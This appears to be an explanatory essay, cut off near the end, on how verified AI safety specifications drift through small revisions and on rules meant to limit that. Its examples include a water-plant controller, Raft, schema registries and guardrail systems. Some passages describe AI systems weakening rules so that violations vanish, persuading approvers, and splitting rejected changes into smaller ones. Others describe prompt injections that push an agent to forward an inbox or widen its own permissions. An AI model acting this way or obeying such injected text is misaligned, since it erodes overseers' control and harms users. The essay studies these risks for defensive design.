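# Formal limits on how a verified safety specification may be revised

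## Why verifying every version does not stop a specification from drifting

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, chip designs and some critical software, and several groups of AI researchers want to extend it to advanced AI, so that a system would act only after a computer had checked a proof that its actions stay within a formal safety specification. Any such specification is likely to be revised eventually, because equipment and knowledge change and the first version will have missed things. A meta-specification is a formal rule about which revisions, or which whole sequences of versions, are permissible.

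The case for limiting how a specification may be revised is that proving a system meets the current version gives no information about the next one. A long series of small revisions can therefore produce a specification that nobody would have approved at the outset, even though every version had a valid proof.

### What a proof establishes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. For a water plant, it would cover how chlorine mixes, how sensors respond and how quickly a pump stops. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and its terms get their meaning from the world model. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in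 that world model. The result can be a yes, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that becomes exact as computing time grows.

These guarantees are relative to the world model, and the paper bounds the effect of model error in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proven to always meet its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 90% after a thousand steps.

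Let *B* be the set of everything the system can do in the world model and *S* the set of everything the specification allows. A successful proof establishes *B* ⊆ *S*, meaning that the specification allows everything the system can do in the world model. A revision replaces *S* with *S′*, and a fresh proof establishes *B* ⊆ *S′*. Neither proof compares *S* with *S′*. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system by three criteria, none of which refers to an earlier specification. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, the verifier should deliver a quantitative guarantee, and the world model should cover all the relevant future effects.

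That is a fair choice for a paper about how to get even one adequate guarantee. The paper does suggest that an operator could deploy a system for a limited period and have it shut down, or move to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. But this rechecks only the system, against whatever specification is in force at the time. The paper also predicts that verification will cost less once satisfactory specifications exist, because developers can check each new AI system against them. That saving depends on the specifications staying the same, or at least changing in a way that people can trust.

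### Tightening, loosening, baseline and drift

Treating a specification as a set gives the terms used to describe revisions exact meanings. A behaviour is a complete record of one possible run of the system and its surroundings, including every concentration reading, every alarm, and every moment at which the pump was on or off. The specification allows some conceivable behaviours and forbids the rest, and *S* is the set of those it allows.

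A version is the specification in force at a given time, and a revision is the step from one version to the next. A revision is a tightening if the new version allows only behaviours that the old one allowed (*S′* ⊆ *S*), and a loosening if it allows at least one behaviour that the old one forbade. A revision that bans a thousand behaviours and allows one new one is still a loosening, because the new behaviour could be the dangerous one.

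The baseline, *S*₀, is the first approved version of the specification. Drift is cumulative movement away from the baseline that isn't visible in any single revision. After *n* revisions, the concern is the set of behaviours that *S*ₙ allows but *S*₀ forbade. A reviewer who compares *S*ₙ only with the version before it never sees that whole set.

Verification is also a poor safeguard against drift when it is the only test for a revision, because it can reject a tighter specification but not a looser one. If a revision only adds permitted behaviours, so that *S* ⊆ *S′*, any proof of *B* ⊆ *S* also proves *B* ⊆ *S′*. In the extreme case, every system satisfies a specification that allows everything. A tighter specification can fail verification because the system may do something that the new version forbids.

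### Five proposals for a water plant

An invented example shows how this plays out. An AI system controls the dosing of chlorine into drinking water. The baseline contains two requirements: the concentration never exceeds 4.0 milligrams per litre, and the pump shuts down within 10 seconds of every alarm. The plant has twelve sensors, and the world model defines an alarm as any one of them tripping. Five proposals arrive, in this order:

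1. Raise the concentration limit by 0.1 mg/L.
2. Cut the time allowed for shutdown to 8 seconds.
3. Raise the concentration limit by 0.1 mg/L.
4. Leave the text of the specification alone, but redefine "alarm" in the world model, so that any two sensors must trip instead of any one.
5. Raise the concentration limit by 0.1 mg/L.

If the operators accept all five, the specification develops as follows.

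| Version | Limit (mg/L) | Time for shutdown | Sensors needed for an alarm | Step from the version before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0 | 10 s | 1 | |
| After proposal 1 | 4.1 | 10 s | 1 | Loosening |
| After proposal 2 | 4.1 | 8 s | 1 | Tightening |
| After proposal 3 | 4.2 | 8 s | 1 | Loosening |
| After proposal 4 | 4.2 | 8 s | 2 | Loosening, with no change in the text |
| After proposal 5 | 4.3 | 8 s | 2 | Loosening |

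Redefining "alarm" loosens the specification because it permits more behaviours, even though the wording of the shutdown requirement has not changed. A run in which one sensor trips and the pump keeps going for an hour violated that requirement under the old world model. Under the new one, the requirement does not apply to this run because no alarm has occurred.

Suppose a cautious controller, in the world model, never lets the concentration rise above 3.8 mg/L, stops the pump within 6 seconds of the first sensor tripping, and keeps it off until all twelve sensors have cleared. It meets the baseline and every later version, since 3.8 is below every limit in the table, 6 seconds is inside both deadlines, and whenever two sensors have tripped, at least one has. Of the five proposals, only the shorter deadline requires a new argument. A controller that took 9 seconds to stop the pump would pass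 at the baseline and after the first rise in the limit, then fail when the deadline dropped to 8 seconds, and none of the other four proposals could have made it fail.

Nothing has gone wrong yet with the cautious controller, because its behaviour has not changed. But suppose the operators retune it after each approval to take full advantage of the new version of the specification. It then lets the concentration rise to 0.05 mg/L below the current limit and stops the pump 7 seconds after whatever is currently defined as an alarm. Each retuned controller passes verification against the version in force, but the last one allows up to 4.25 mg/L and keeps dosing when a single sensor trips, both of which the baseline forbade. All six proofs, one for the baseline and one after each proposal, are correct.

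No single proposal raised the limit by more than 2.5%, but together they raised it by 7.5%, and forty such rises would double it. Drift is not necessarily harmful, and some of these changes might be sensible. Requiring two sensors to agree, for example, is a common remedy for false alarms. But the five changes were considered separately, and no one considered whether a limit of 4.3 mg/L combined with a less sensitive alarm was acceptable.

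### A documented case

Something close to this happened in a real project to verify a controller for two connected water tanks, described in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026). Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if it can check every inference. The project began with nine files that stated the definitions and main theorems and left ten proofs unfinished. ChatGPT proposed proofs and supporting lemmas, Isabelle checked them, and the developer chose which state to build on next. The repository grew to sixteen files, and Isabelle accepted all of it with no gaps or added axioms.

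The researchers then compared the grown version with the original outline and found that the formal content of 16 of the outline's 100 named declarations had changed. The main theorem was supposed to show that the controller guarantees four things: no overflow, settling within a bounded time, stable tracking of the target level, and availability. The grown version still listed all four in the theorem's conclusion, but it also assumed the last three, so the theorem established only the first. Another edit changed "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a full tank counted as safe and the monitor reported no problem.

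Woodcock and colleagues call this theory drift, an accumulation of "locally reasonable edits". Isabelle made no errors. When the team deliberately weakened a target theorem to something trivial, Isabelle accepted the file, and only a separate checker that compares each edit with a list of authorised changes rejected it.

This evidence comes from only one project, whose team classified the sixteen changes itself, without independent review. Several of the changes were legitimate. Four gave meaning to placeholders that needed it or reorganised definitions around them, and four more made the argument sounder but narrowed the range of plants it covered. The drift also occurred in a design under development, not in the live specification of a deployed AI. Still, it shows that a long series of machine-checked steps can end with a weaker claim under the same theorem name, and the weakening was found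 only by comparing the result with the original.

### When the AI system writes or defends the revisions

Human engineers can cause drift without AI, but AI may also take part in revising specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and produce cases where two candidates differ. This help would be useful, since writing good specifications is among the hardest parts of the programme, but it would also put an AI system in a position to shape the limits on its own conduct.

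*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes how a specification can drift. For example, a hospital monitor may check a rule that staff must respond to a low-oxygen alert within a fixed time. If violations start to pile up, either the ward has changed and the old limit no longer fits, or care has become worse, and the monitor alone cannot distinguish the two. A learning system that is free to rewrite the rule can make the violations disappear by weakening it. This can happen without ill intent if the system's measure of success improves when the rule gets easier.

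Selection can have the same effect even if every candidate passes a check. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that update their own memory, tools and workflows, and it distinguishes the safety of one update from the safety of a sequence. Passing a check shows that an update complies with the controls in place at that step, but those controls may omit things that matter. If the agent keeps whichever updates worked best locally, those choices can add up to drift. The survey presents this as a possible mechanism and does not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. In the water plant, the equivalent would be keeping a proposer's suggestions whenever they reduce shutdowns.

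Human approval may not be a sufficient safeguard, because an AI system that cannot approve its own proposal may still be able to persuade the people who can. A useful rule therefore has to hold whoever proposes the revision. Lanotte's framework assumes nothing about the correctness of the proposer, which may be a neural network, a statistical procedure or a language model. A separate component with fixed criteria decides whether a candidate can take effect. Proof checking already works this way, since a short program can check a proof without regard to who found it. A meta-specification would need to do the same for revisions.

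### Provable meta-contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) gave an early statement of the idea for AI in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that proof is the only dependable way to control artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Their basic unit is the provable contract, secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a device acts. For instance, a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety. They also proposed provable meta-contracts, which "impose formal constraints on the creation or modification of other provable contracts".

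Tegmark and Omohundro's paper gives three examples of what a meta-contract might do. It might define a voting procedure for updating a contract, require that contracts obey local laws, or, at the highest level, encode basic human values that every contract must satisfy. The paper later adds that people will need meta-contracts to update the terms when conditions change. It contains little else about them, with no formal language for meta-contracts, no theorem about what one would guarantee over many updates, and no worked case. The paper closes with thirteen research challenges, including one on governance, but none is to develop a theory of how contracts may change.

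The water plant shows how much the illustrations leave undecided. A voting procedure determines who decides but doesn't limit what they may decide, so all five proposals pass with enough votes. The same paper warns that advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people, including voters, through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. A requirement to obey local law would stop the limit from rising only if the law capped it, and would prevent the redefinition of "alarm" only if the law defined the term. Nobody has a formal statement of basic human values, and the paper concedes that even a much simpler requirement, "Don't harm humans", still lacks one.

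Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to control the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing was missing, while AI wrote the code and the proofs. This division of labour protects the proof checker well but the specification less well, because the AI's help can itself be a series of small suggestions, each reasonable on its own. A working meta-specification has to define what a reviewer or program should compare a proposed version with, and the most natural candidate is the version it replaces.

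## Comparing each revision with the version before it

The most common rule for revisions compares each proposed version with the one in force. It accepts the proposal if the difference is small enough or the two versions are compatible in some defined sense. Programmers usually review software this way, reading only the lines that would change.

The rule has several advantages. A reviewer needs only two documents, and the hundredth revision takes no more work to check than the first. Teams at different sites can apply the rule without sharing a revision history. Each revision starts from a version that people have been using, so a small change will probably have small effects and be easy to undo.

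Comparing each revision with the version before it also avoids the need to agree on a baseline. People who disagree about what the original limits should have been can still agree that a particular change is minor. The first approved version is often the least informed one, and it can become outdated. Suppose the water plant replaces its pump and sensors after ten years. The 10-second shutdown deadline suited the old pump, so a comparison with the baseline would partly measure how far the specification has moved from limits meant for equipment the plant no longer has.

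Whether the rule also prevents drift depends on a single property of the relation it checks.

### Why transitivity matters

A → B means that the rule permits a revision from version A to version B. The rule is transitive if A → B and B → C always imply A → C.

Suppose the rule is transitive and the operators make *n* permitted revisions, S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ. Then S₀ → Sₙ, and the proof takes three steps:

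1. After one revision, S₀ → S₁ holds, because the rule permitted that revision.
2. Suppose that S₀ → Sₖ holds after *k* revisions. The rule also permitted the next one, so Sₖ → Sₖ₊₁. Transitivity then gives S₀ → Sₖ₊₁.
3. Repeating step 2 until *k* + 1 = *n* gives S₀ → Sₙ.

So a reviewer who only ever looks at neighbouring versions still gets a guarantee about the baseline.

If the rule is not transitive, there are three versions A, B and C for which A → B and B → C hold but A → C does not. If A is the baseline, two permitted revisions lead to C, which the rule would have rejected as a direct revision of A. Some chains of permitted revisions return to the baseline, but the rule does not prevent others from ending at a version it would have rejected at the outset.

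Transitivity alone does not make a rule useful, because a rule that permits every revision is also transitive. A more informative example is a rule that permits only tightening, which is transitive because a subset of a subset is a subset. A rule that requires each version to do at least as well as the last on a fixed test is also transitive. A rule that tolerates a slightly worse result each time is not, because the losses can add up over several revisions. Most practical rules include such a tolerance, because without one they would block many harmless changes.

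### What a cap of 2.5% per revision allows

One possible rule is that no number in the specification may loosen by more than 2.5% in one revision. The first proposal for the water plant raises the chlorine limit from 4.0 to 4.1 mg/L, which is exactly 2.5%. The third and fifth each raise it by another 0.1 mg/L, which is 2.44% and then 2.38% of the limit before the change. The cap does not apply to the other two proposals, because shortening the shutdown deadline tightens the specification and redefining "alarm" changes no number in its text. The rule therefore allows all five proposals, and the limit ends at 4.3 mg/L. It would have rejected a single proposal to go from 4.0 to 4.3, a rise of 7.5%.

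The increases compound. After *n* revisions at the cap, the limit is 4.0 × 1.025ⁿ mg/L, which first passes 8 mg/L, double the original limit, at the 29th revision. A stricter cap only delays the doubling, to the 56th revision at 1.25% and the 70th at 1%.

Any cap above zero permits any limit after enough revisions. The cap restricts only the speed of change, and only if something else restricts how often revisions occur. An organisation that revises its specification once a year would need 29 years to double the limit, but an AI system that submits proposals every hour could do it in little more than a day if the reviewers kept up. A proposer whose large revision fails can also split it into smaller ones that pass. This doesn't require bad intent, because splitting a rejected change into smaller ones is ordinary good practice in engineering.

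### Raft's membership bug

Raft is a protocol for keeping identical copies of a log on a group of servers, so that a database survives the failure of some servers. A decision becomes final once a majority of the group has recorded it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one server, so every later majority includes a server that recorded the decision.

Changing a group's membership puts agreement among its servers at risk, because a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one may have no server in common. Diego Ongaro's dissertation on Raft therefore includes a method that adds or removes only one server at a time, which ensures that any two such majorities overlap.

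*Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration*, a 2021 paper on changing the membership of such groups, notes that Raft's original publication gave no formal specification or proof for this part of the protocol. Amos and Zhang (2015), in *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm*, set out to formalise it for a class project, and Zhang found a sequence of events that breaks the single-server method:

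1. Servers 1 to 4 form the group, and server 1 leads it. Server 1 starts to add server 5, sends the new membership list to server 5 alone, and then goes offline.
2. Servers 2, 3 and 4 elect server 2 as leader. It removes server 1, leaving a group of three. Two servers are a majority of three, so the removal is final once servers 2 and 3 have recorded it.
3. Server 1 comes back, still using its list of five, and stands for election. Servers 1, 4 and 5 vote for it, which is a majority of five.
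4. None of those three servers has a record of the removal. Server 1 overwrites it on all the others, and a decision that was supposed to be final disappears.

Each of the two new groups differs from the original by one server, so its majorities overlap with the original's. But the new groups differ from each other by two servers, and their majorities need not overlap. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) describes this as overlap between parent and child but not between siblings. This example also shows that overlap is not transitive. Overlap works in both directions, so two permitted steps lead from one new group through the original to the other, even though the two new groups are incompatible.

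Ongaro's fix keeps the one-server rule but requires a new leader to finalize one entry of its own before it changes the membership, so that no rival change left over from an earlier leader can take effect. This works because Raft needs overlap only between groups that could be making decisions at the same time. Six single-server changes can turn the group {1, 2, 3} into {4, 5, 6}, which shares no member with it, and this is harmless because the old group can no longer decide anything. A safety specification differs because the reasons for forbidding something at the baseline may be just as good after the baseline has been replaced.

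### Data formats that must stay readable

Programs that exchange data through Kafka, a system for streams of messages, often rely on a schema registry, which checks each new version of a schema, or message format, before programs can use it. Confluent's registry offers a "backward" check, the default, which ensures that a program using the new schema can read data written with the previous version. Its "backward transitive" check ensures the same for every earlier version.

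Suppose version 1 of a customer record has no field for a favourite colour. Version 2 adds one with a default value of "green", so a program using version 2 can read version 1 records by filling in the default. Version 3 keeps the field but removes the default value. A program using version 3 can read version 2 records, because they all contain a colour. It can't read version 1 records, because they contain no colour and version 3 has no default value to fill in. Both revisions pass the default check, but the transitive check rejects version 3.

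Confluent's documentation says that backward compatibility is the default mainly so that users can rewind a program to the beginning of a stream and reread it. The default check doesn't guarantee this once a schema has three versions. The documentation describes this gap and recommends the transitive setting for one of the three formats it supports. StreamNative's *Schema evolution* describes another registry with the same default, which also has a setting that rejects every version after the first.

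The remedy is easy here because the registry stores every version and a program compares them. Compatibility also has an exact definition, so there is nothing to dispute when a check fails. Judgements that two things are equivalent usually have neither advantage.

### Equivalent medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate, rather than that it is safe and effective. The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an older device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, many of which nobody ever assessed.

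*The 510(k) ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. The FDA cleared the implant, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry spanned more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup that fits into the pelvis. The clearance rested on three features: a porous surface that bone can grow into, a metal-on-metal joint, and unusually large heads, 57 to 63 mm across. DePuy compared individual features with different predicates, none of which had all three.

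In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of these implants had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements as a whole. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year. Australian data showed the higher rate after only nine months, so a clinical trial might well have caught it.

Ardaugh and colleagues chose this implant because it had failed, so the study can't show how often chains of equivalence end in failure. It does show two ways a chain can mislead. One is that comparing features separately reveals little about their combined effect. The same problem arises when a higher chlorine limit and a less sensitive alarm are judged separately.

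The other concerns the oldest version in the chain, because a guarantee relative to a baseline is of little use if the baseline is bad. The chain for the metal-on-metal joint ended at three designs from before 1976, long off the market because they failed much more often than other hips. Redberg pointed out in an interview with UCSF (2013), her university, that even recalled devices could serve as predicates. Checking the ASR XL directly against its oldest predicates, as a transitive rule in effect does, would not have helped much, because those designs failed so often.

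### Artikis's limit on distance

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) includes a rule of this kind in a formal specification for groups of software agents whose owners have competing interests. The agents share a resource, such as a processor, under rules about who may use it, and they can vote to change those rules while the system is running.

The specification has a fixed part and several degrees of freedom, which are the parts that the agents may change. In the main example there are three:

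- How the system chooses the next user, with four options, such as first come, first served.
- How many times in a row the same agent may have the resource, which can be 3, 6 or 9.
- Whether the user may do anything with the resource or only what it asked to do.

Choosing one value for each of the three parameters gives a "specification point", so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 points. Three are inconsistent because they give priority to agents that ask for a particular use and then let those agents do something else. No agent can propose these three points.

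For the rest, the rule depends on distance. Designers rank the values of each degree of freedom as whole numbers and choose a way of measuring the distance between two points, for example by adding up the differences, with weights if some matter more. An agent may propose a new point only if

distance(proposed point, current point) ≤ threshold.

Artikis says the aim is to favour gradual change. A further condition requires the expected utility of the new rules to reach a set minimum or exceed that of the current rules. Expected utility measures how well the whole system should perform under a set of rules, based, for example, on average waiting time.

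The water plant fits this scheme if its degrees of freedom are the concentration limit, the shutdown time and the number of sensors needed for an alarm. One unit of distance can be 0.1 mg/L, one second or one sensor, and the distance between two versions is the sum of their differences in these units.

| After proposal | Distance from the version before | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
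| 1 (limit up by 0.1 mg/L) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (shutdown in 8 s) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (limit up by 0.1 mg/L) | 1 | 4 |
| 4 (two sensors for an alarm) | 1 | 5 |
| 5 (limit up by 0.1 mg/L) | 1 | 6 |

A threshold of 2 permits all five proposals, though the last version is at a distance of 6 from the baseline. A threshold of 1 is worse because it rules out only the shorter shutdown time, the one proposal that tightens the specification. Distance is the same in both directions, so a limit on it applies equally to safer and more dangerous revisions.

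One advantage of the scheme over a cap on numbers is that it can detect the fourth proposal, provided the designers made the definition of an alarm one of the degrees of freedom.

Change can accumulate in two other ways. First, the threshold can grow between revisions, as in a case Artikis describes, so that the agents can then reach a point that was previously too far away. Second, the limit only determines which proposals are permitted. An agent that makes a forbidden proposal may be punished, but the proposal still takes effect if the others vote for it.

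In Artikis's example run, changing the resource rules requires a 75% majority. Two of the six voting agents want the next user chosen at random, because they would get the resource sooner. To get this, one first proposes that a simple majority should be enough. This proposal is permissible and passes by five votes to one. The other then proposes random selection. This is forbidden because it would lower the expected utility, so the proposer loses its vote. The proposal still passes by three votes to two, a 60% majority that would have failed under the original voting rule.

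Artikis wrote the run as an illustration, with arbitrary thresholds, so it isn't evidence about how real agents behave. But it shows that checking each step can miss a plan whose first step looks harmless. The vote to relax the voting rule met every condition, and its main effect was to let the next change through.

### VEPA and the policy it replaces

A recent system applies the same idea to AI agents, with a language model as the proposer. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses each action an agent is about to take. The guardrail follows a policy made of explicit rules, such as refusing to send confidential data to anyone outside the organisation. After each round of use, feedback labels some of the actions as ones that the guardrail should have allowed or refused, and the policy changes in response:

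1. A language model proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. The system tries up to 30 patches per update.
2. A verifier rejects any patched policy that is not well-formed or that contains a conflict, meaning two rules that give opposite answers for the same possible action.
3. The system scores each surviving policy on how many past failures it repairs and on how much it regresses. A regression is an action that the previous policy decided correctly and the new one does not.
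4. It chooses the policy whose weaker score is highest.
5. A new rule affects decisions only after enough labelled examples support it. With the default settings, this takes 13 examples if none contradict the rule, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

Only well-formedness and freedom from conflict are hard constraints. They apply to each version separately, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that every version in use satisfies them. But a policy with a single rule that allows everything would satisfy them too. The regression score connects each version to the one before it, but the system only tries to keep regression low.

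Suppose one candidate scores 0.60 on repairing failures and 1.00 on preserving what the previous policy got right, while another scores 0.90 on repairs and 0.92 on preservation. Step 4 picks the second because its lower score is 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the first, and some behaviour that used to be correct is lost. The next update is compared with this new policy, so the lost cases no longer count as regressions. But the system keeps all the labelled examples, and the lost cases join the failures that later patches are meant to repair.

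The approach performed well in tests. The researchers used three collections of recorded agent actions, with 3,293 examples in all, and scored decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that here gives equal weight to allowing and refusing. They compared VEPA with several alternatives, including LiSA and AGrail, two guardrails that store what they learn as written notes for a language model. These are the results when the three collections were mixed:

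| Guardrail | F1, standard test | F1, 10% of labels wrong | F1, 20 rounds | F1, 30 rounds | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 8.5% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 7.5% |

Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's score by 0.13, far more than removing any other part. But most of these scores cover only the actions that VEPA's active rules decide. By the end, those were 80% to 89% of all actions in the separate collections. At 30 rounds, the gap between VEPA and LiSA was smaller than the variation between runs. VEPA still scored higher when a language model handled the remaining actions and every action counted.

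VEPA's score changes little as the runs get longer (0.86 after 10 rounds, 0.87 after 20 and 0.85 after 30), which is encouraging, but the tests could not have revealed the kind of drift that matters here. The labels come from fixed collections, so the standard of correct behaviour stays the same throughout. The researchers corrupted some labels, either at random or within one type of attack, but they did not test feedback that becomes steadily more lenient, as it might if operators got used to the agent or the agent persuaded them to be.

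In the water plant, operators might begin to label doses between 4.0 and 4.1 mg/L as wrongly refused. The previous policy then counts as mistaken about those doses, so a patch that allows them scores as a repair rather than a regression. The same can happen for doses up to 4.2, and then up to 4.3. Each policy along the way is well-formed and free of conflict. Redefining "alarm" is harder because no patch can change VEPA's vocabulary. But another language model translates raw events into that vocabulary, and the researchers acknowledge that this model can make mistakes.

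The strongest protection against such a slide is the evidence requirement, because it draws on every label since the start. Earlier labels marking a 4.05 mg/L dose as unacceptable would count against a rule that allows it. This protection is limited because the proposer can write a narrower rule that leaves out the contradicting examples, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a rule's evidence may include the examples that inspired it. The evidence threshold is also low. After 13 supporting examples and no contradictions, there is still about a 49% chance under their model that the rule is wrong more than 5% of the time. That calculation applies to one rule at one moment, and the researchers say it gives no guarantee over a whole deployment, in which the system repeats the check after every round.

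A hard constraint against regression would require each patch to keep every correct decision the previous policy made on labelled examples. The set of correctly decided examples could then never shrink over any sequence of patches. But one mislabelled example could block a needed repair indefinitely, and lenient new labels would still loosen the policy on cases the old labels did not cover.

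## Allowing revisions only to tighten

Even small loosenings can add up over enough revisions, and the simplest remedy is to allow none. Under a tightening-only rule, a revision from *S* to *S′* may take effect only if *S′* ⊆ *S*, meaning the old version already allowed everything the new one allows.

The rule appeals to people who build secure systems because it works no matter who proposes the revision. An attacker who wrote every proposal could make the system less useful but could never get it to permit anything new. Like other rules that compare a proposal with the current version, it needs no revision history. For many kinds of specification, a computer can do the check in a fraction of a second, so people need to review only the proposals that would loosen something.

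### Why the baseline's prohibitions last

If every revision is a tightening, the versions form a chain:

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *S*ₙ

A behaviour that the baseline forbids lies outside *S*₀, so it also lies outside every later set. A proof that a system meets one version also shows that it meets every earlier version, including the baseline.

People write specifications as formulas rather than as lists of behaviours, so a check has to compare formulas. Let φ be true of exactly the behaviours the old version allows, and φ′ of exactly those the new version allows. The revision is a tightening if φ′ implies φ for every possible behaviour. For example, lowering a limit from 4.0 to 3.9 mg/L is a tightening, because "the concentration never exceeds 3.9 mg/L" implies "the concentration never exceeds 4.0 mg/L".

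*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) develops a closely related idea for data in computer programs. It proposes that a program written for one type of object can safely receive an object of a more specialised type, called a subtype, if anything provable about objects of the original type is also true of the subtype's objects. Part of this requirement concerns how objects change over time. A type's specification can include a constraint, a formula that relates an object's value at one moment to its value at any later moment, and the subtype's constraint must imply the original's.

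One of their examples is a "fat set", a collection with a method for inserting items but none for deleting them. Its constraint is that every item present at an earlier state is still present at a later one:

for all *i*: *i* ∈ (set at the earlier state) ⇒ *i* ∈ (set at the later state)

Under a tightening-only rule, the collection of forbidden behaviours is what Liskov and Wing call a fat set, which revisions can add to but never shrink. Their constraint applies to any earlier and later state, even if other states come between them, so every behaviour forbidden by the first version of the specification must still be forbidden by the last.

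Programmers verify such a constraint by checking each method separately, comparing the object just before a call with the object just after it. This is enough for the fat set because keeping every item is a transitive relation. It would fail for a constraint with a tolerance, such as "the limit differs by at most 0.1", because small changes can add up over several calls.

### How a solver compares two versions

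Nobody can test every behaviour one by one, so the check turns the question round and looks for a counterexample. An SMT solver (the initials stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether a formula has a solution, where the formula can mix logic with numbers, text and other data. The solver receives

φ′ and not φ

and searches for something that the new version allows and the old one forbids. If it proves that there is no solution, the revision is a tightening. If it finds one, the revision is a loosening, and the solution is a concrete example that a reviewer can look at. For the first water plant proposal, the solver would look for a concentration that is at most 4.1 but above 4.0, and might return 4.05.

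*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents. It aims to prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. An agent can affect things outside itself only through tool calls, and Progent checks each call against a policy made of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Progent allows a call if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It blocks all other calls, including those that match no rule.

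A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the researchers' running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages.
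3. The agent learns that the Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model, it proposes adding permission to send email.

Progent translates the old and new policies into formulas and makes one solver query for each tool. At step 3, the solver looks for arguments that the new Slack rule accepts and the old one rejects. There are none, because the old rule accepted every recipient, so the update takes effect automatically. Shi and colleagues call this a narrowing. The updates at steps 2 and 4 add calls that were previously impossible, so they are expansions and need approval.

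An update can narrow and expand a policy at once, for example by removing permission to read email and adding permission to send it. In their overview, Shi and colleagues describe an expansion as an update whose set of allowed calls is "strictly larger", which doesn't cover this swap because the old set also contained calls the new one lacks. Under their formal definition, which the algorithm applies, an update is an expansion if the new policy allows any call that the old one did not, however much it removes. The swap therefore goes to the approver as a whole, and refusing it also discards the removal. A system could avoid this by automatically applying the intersection of the two policies, which is always a narrowing, and asking the approver only about the rest.

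Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of calls open to the agent cannot grow without explicit approval. The sets again form a shrinking chain, but each approved expansion starts a new one. The guarantee therefore holds relative to the last approval rather than the first policy, and a series of small approved expansions can produce the same kind of drift as in the chlorine limit.

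### What Progent's tests measured

The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with injected attacks, and on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. A 2024 version of GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 70.3% of those on ASB succeeded. With it, the shares fell to 1.0% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks.

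Those headline figures don't measure the tightening-only rule. The researchers obtained them with an approver that accepts every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdict never stopped anything. They mostly show that the language model wrote good policies. The rule's own contribution appears in a comparison of four settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Treatment of updates | Successful attacks | Main cost |
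|---|---|---|---|
| Updates off | The first policy stays in force | 2.5% | Agents complete fewer tasks than with all updates accepted |
| Refuse expansions | Only narrowings take effect | Slightly below 1.0% | An agent cannot gain a tool that it turns out to need |
| Accept expansions | Every update takes effect | 1.0% | Nothing stops an expansion that an attacker prompted |
| Human review | A person strips out unsuitable rules | 0% | Someone must read the first policy and every expansion |

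Accepting every update was both more secure and more useful than keeping the first policy fixed, probably because most updates narrowed the policy to fit the task more closely. Refusing expansions was only slightly safer than accepting them all, so the strict rule added little security in these tests, where the policy writer was well behaved. The rule is more valuable if the policy writer is compromised. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step, including text that told the model to permit whatever tools the attack needed. With every expansion approved, these raised the attack success rate only marginally.

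The 0% under human review assumes a reviewer who would never, for instance, grant unrestricted use of a tool for sending money or accept an attacker's address as a recipient. A real reviewer who is tired or persuaded might do either.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so people would have had few updates to review. The researchers had permitted harmless read-only tools from the start, which removed many possible reasons to expand the policy. A policy that began with no permissions would probably need approval more often.

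### Access policies at AWS

Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, offers a similar comparison for ordinary access policies, which determine who may read or change what in a customer's account. It announced the check in *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) and suggested that security teams could automatically approve policies that pass and review the rest more closely.

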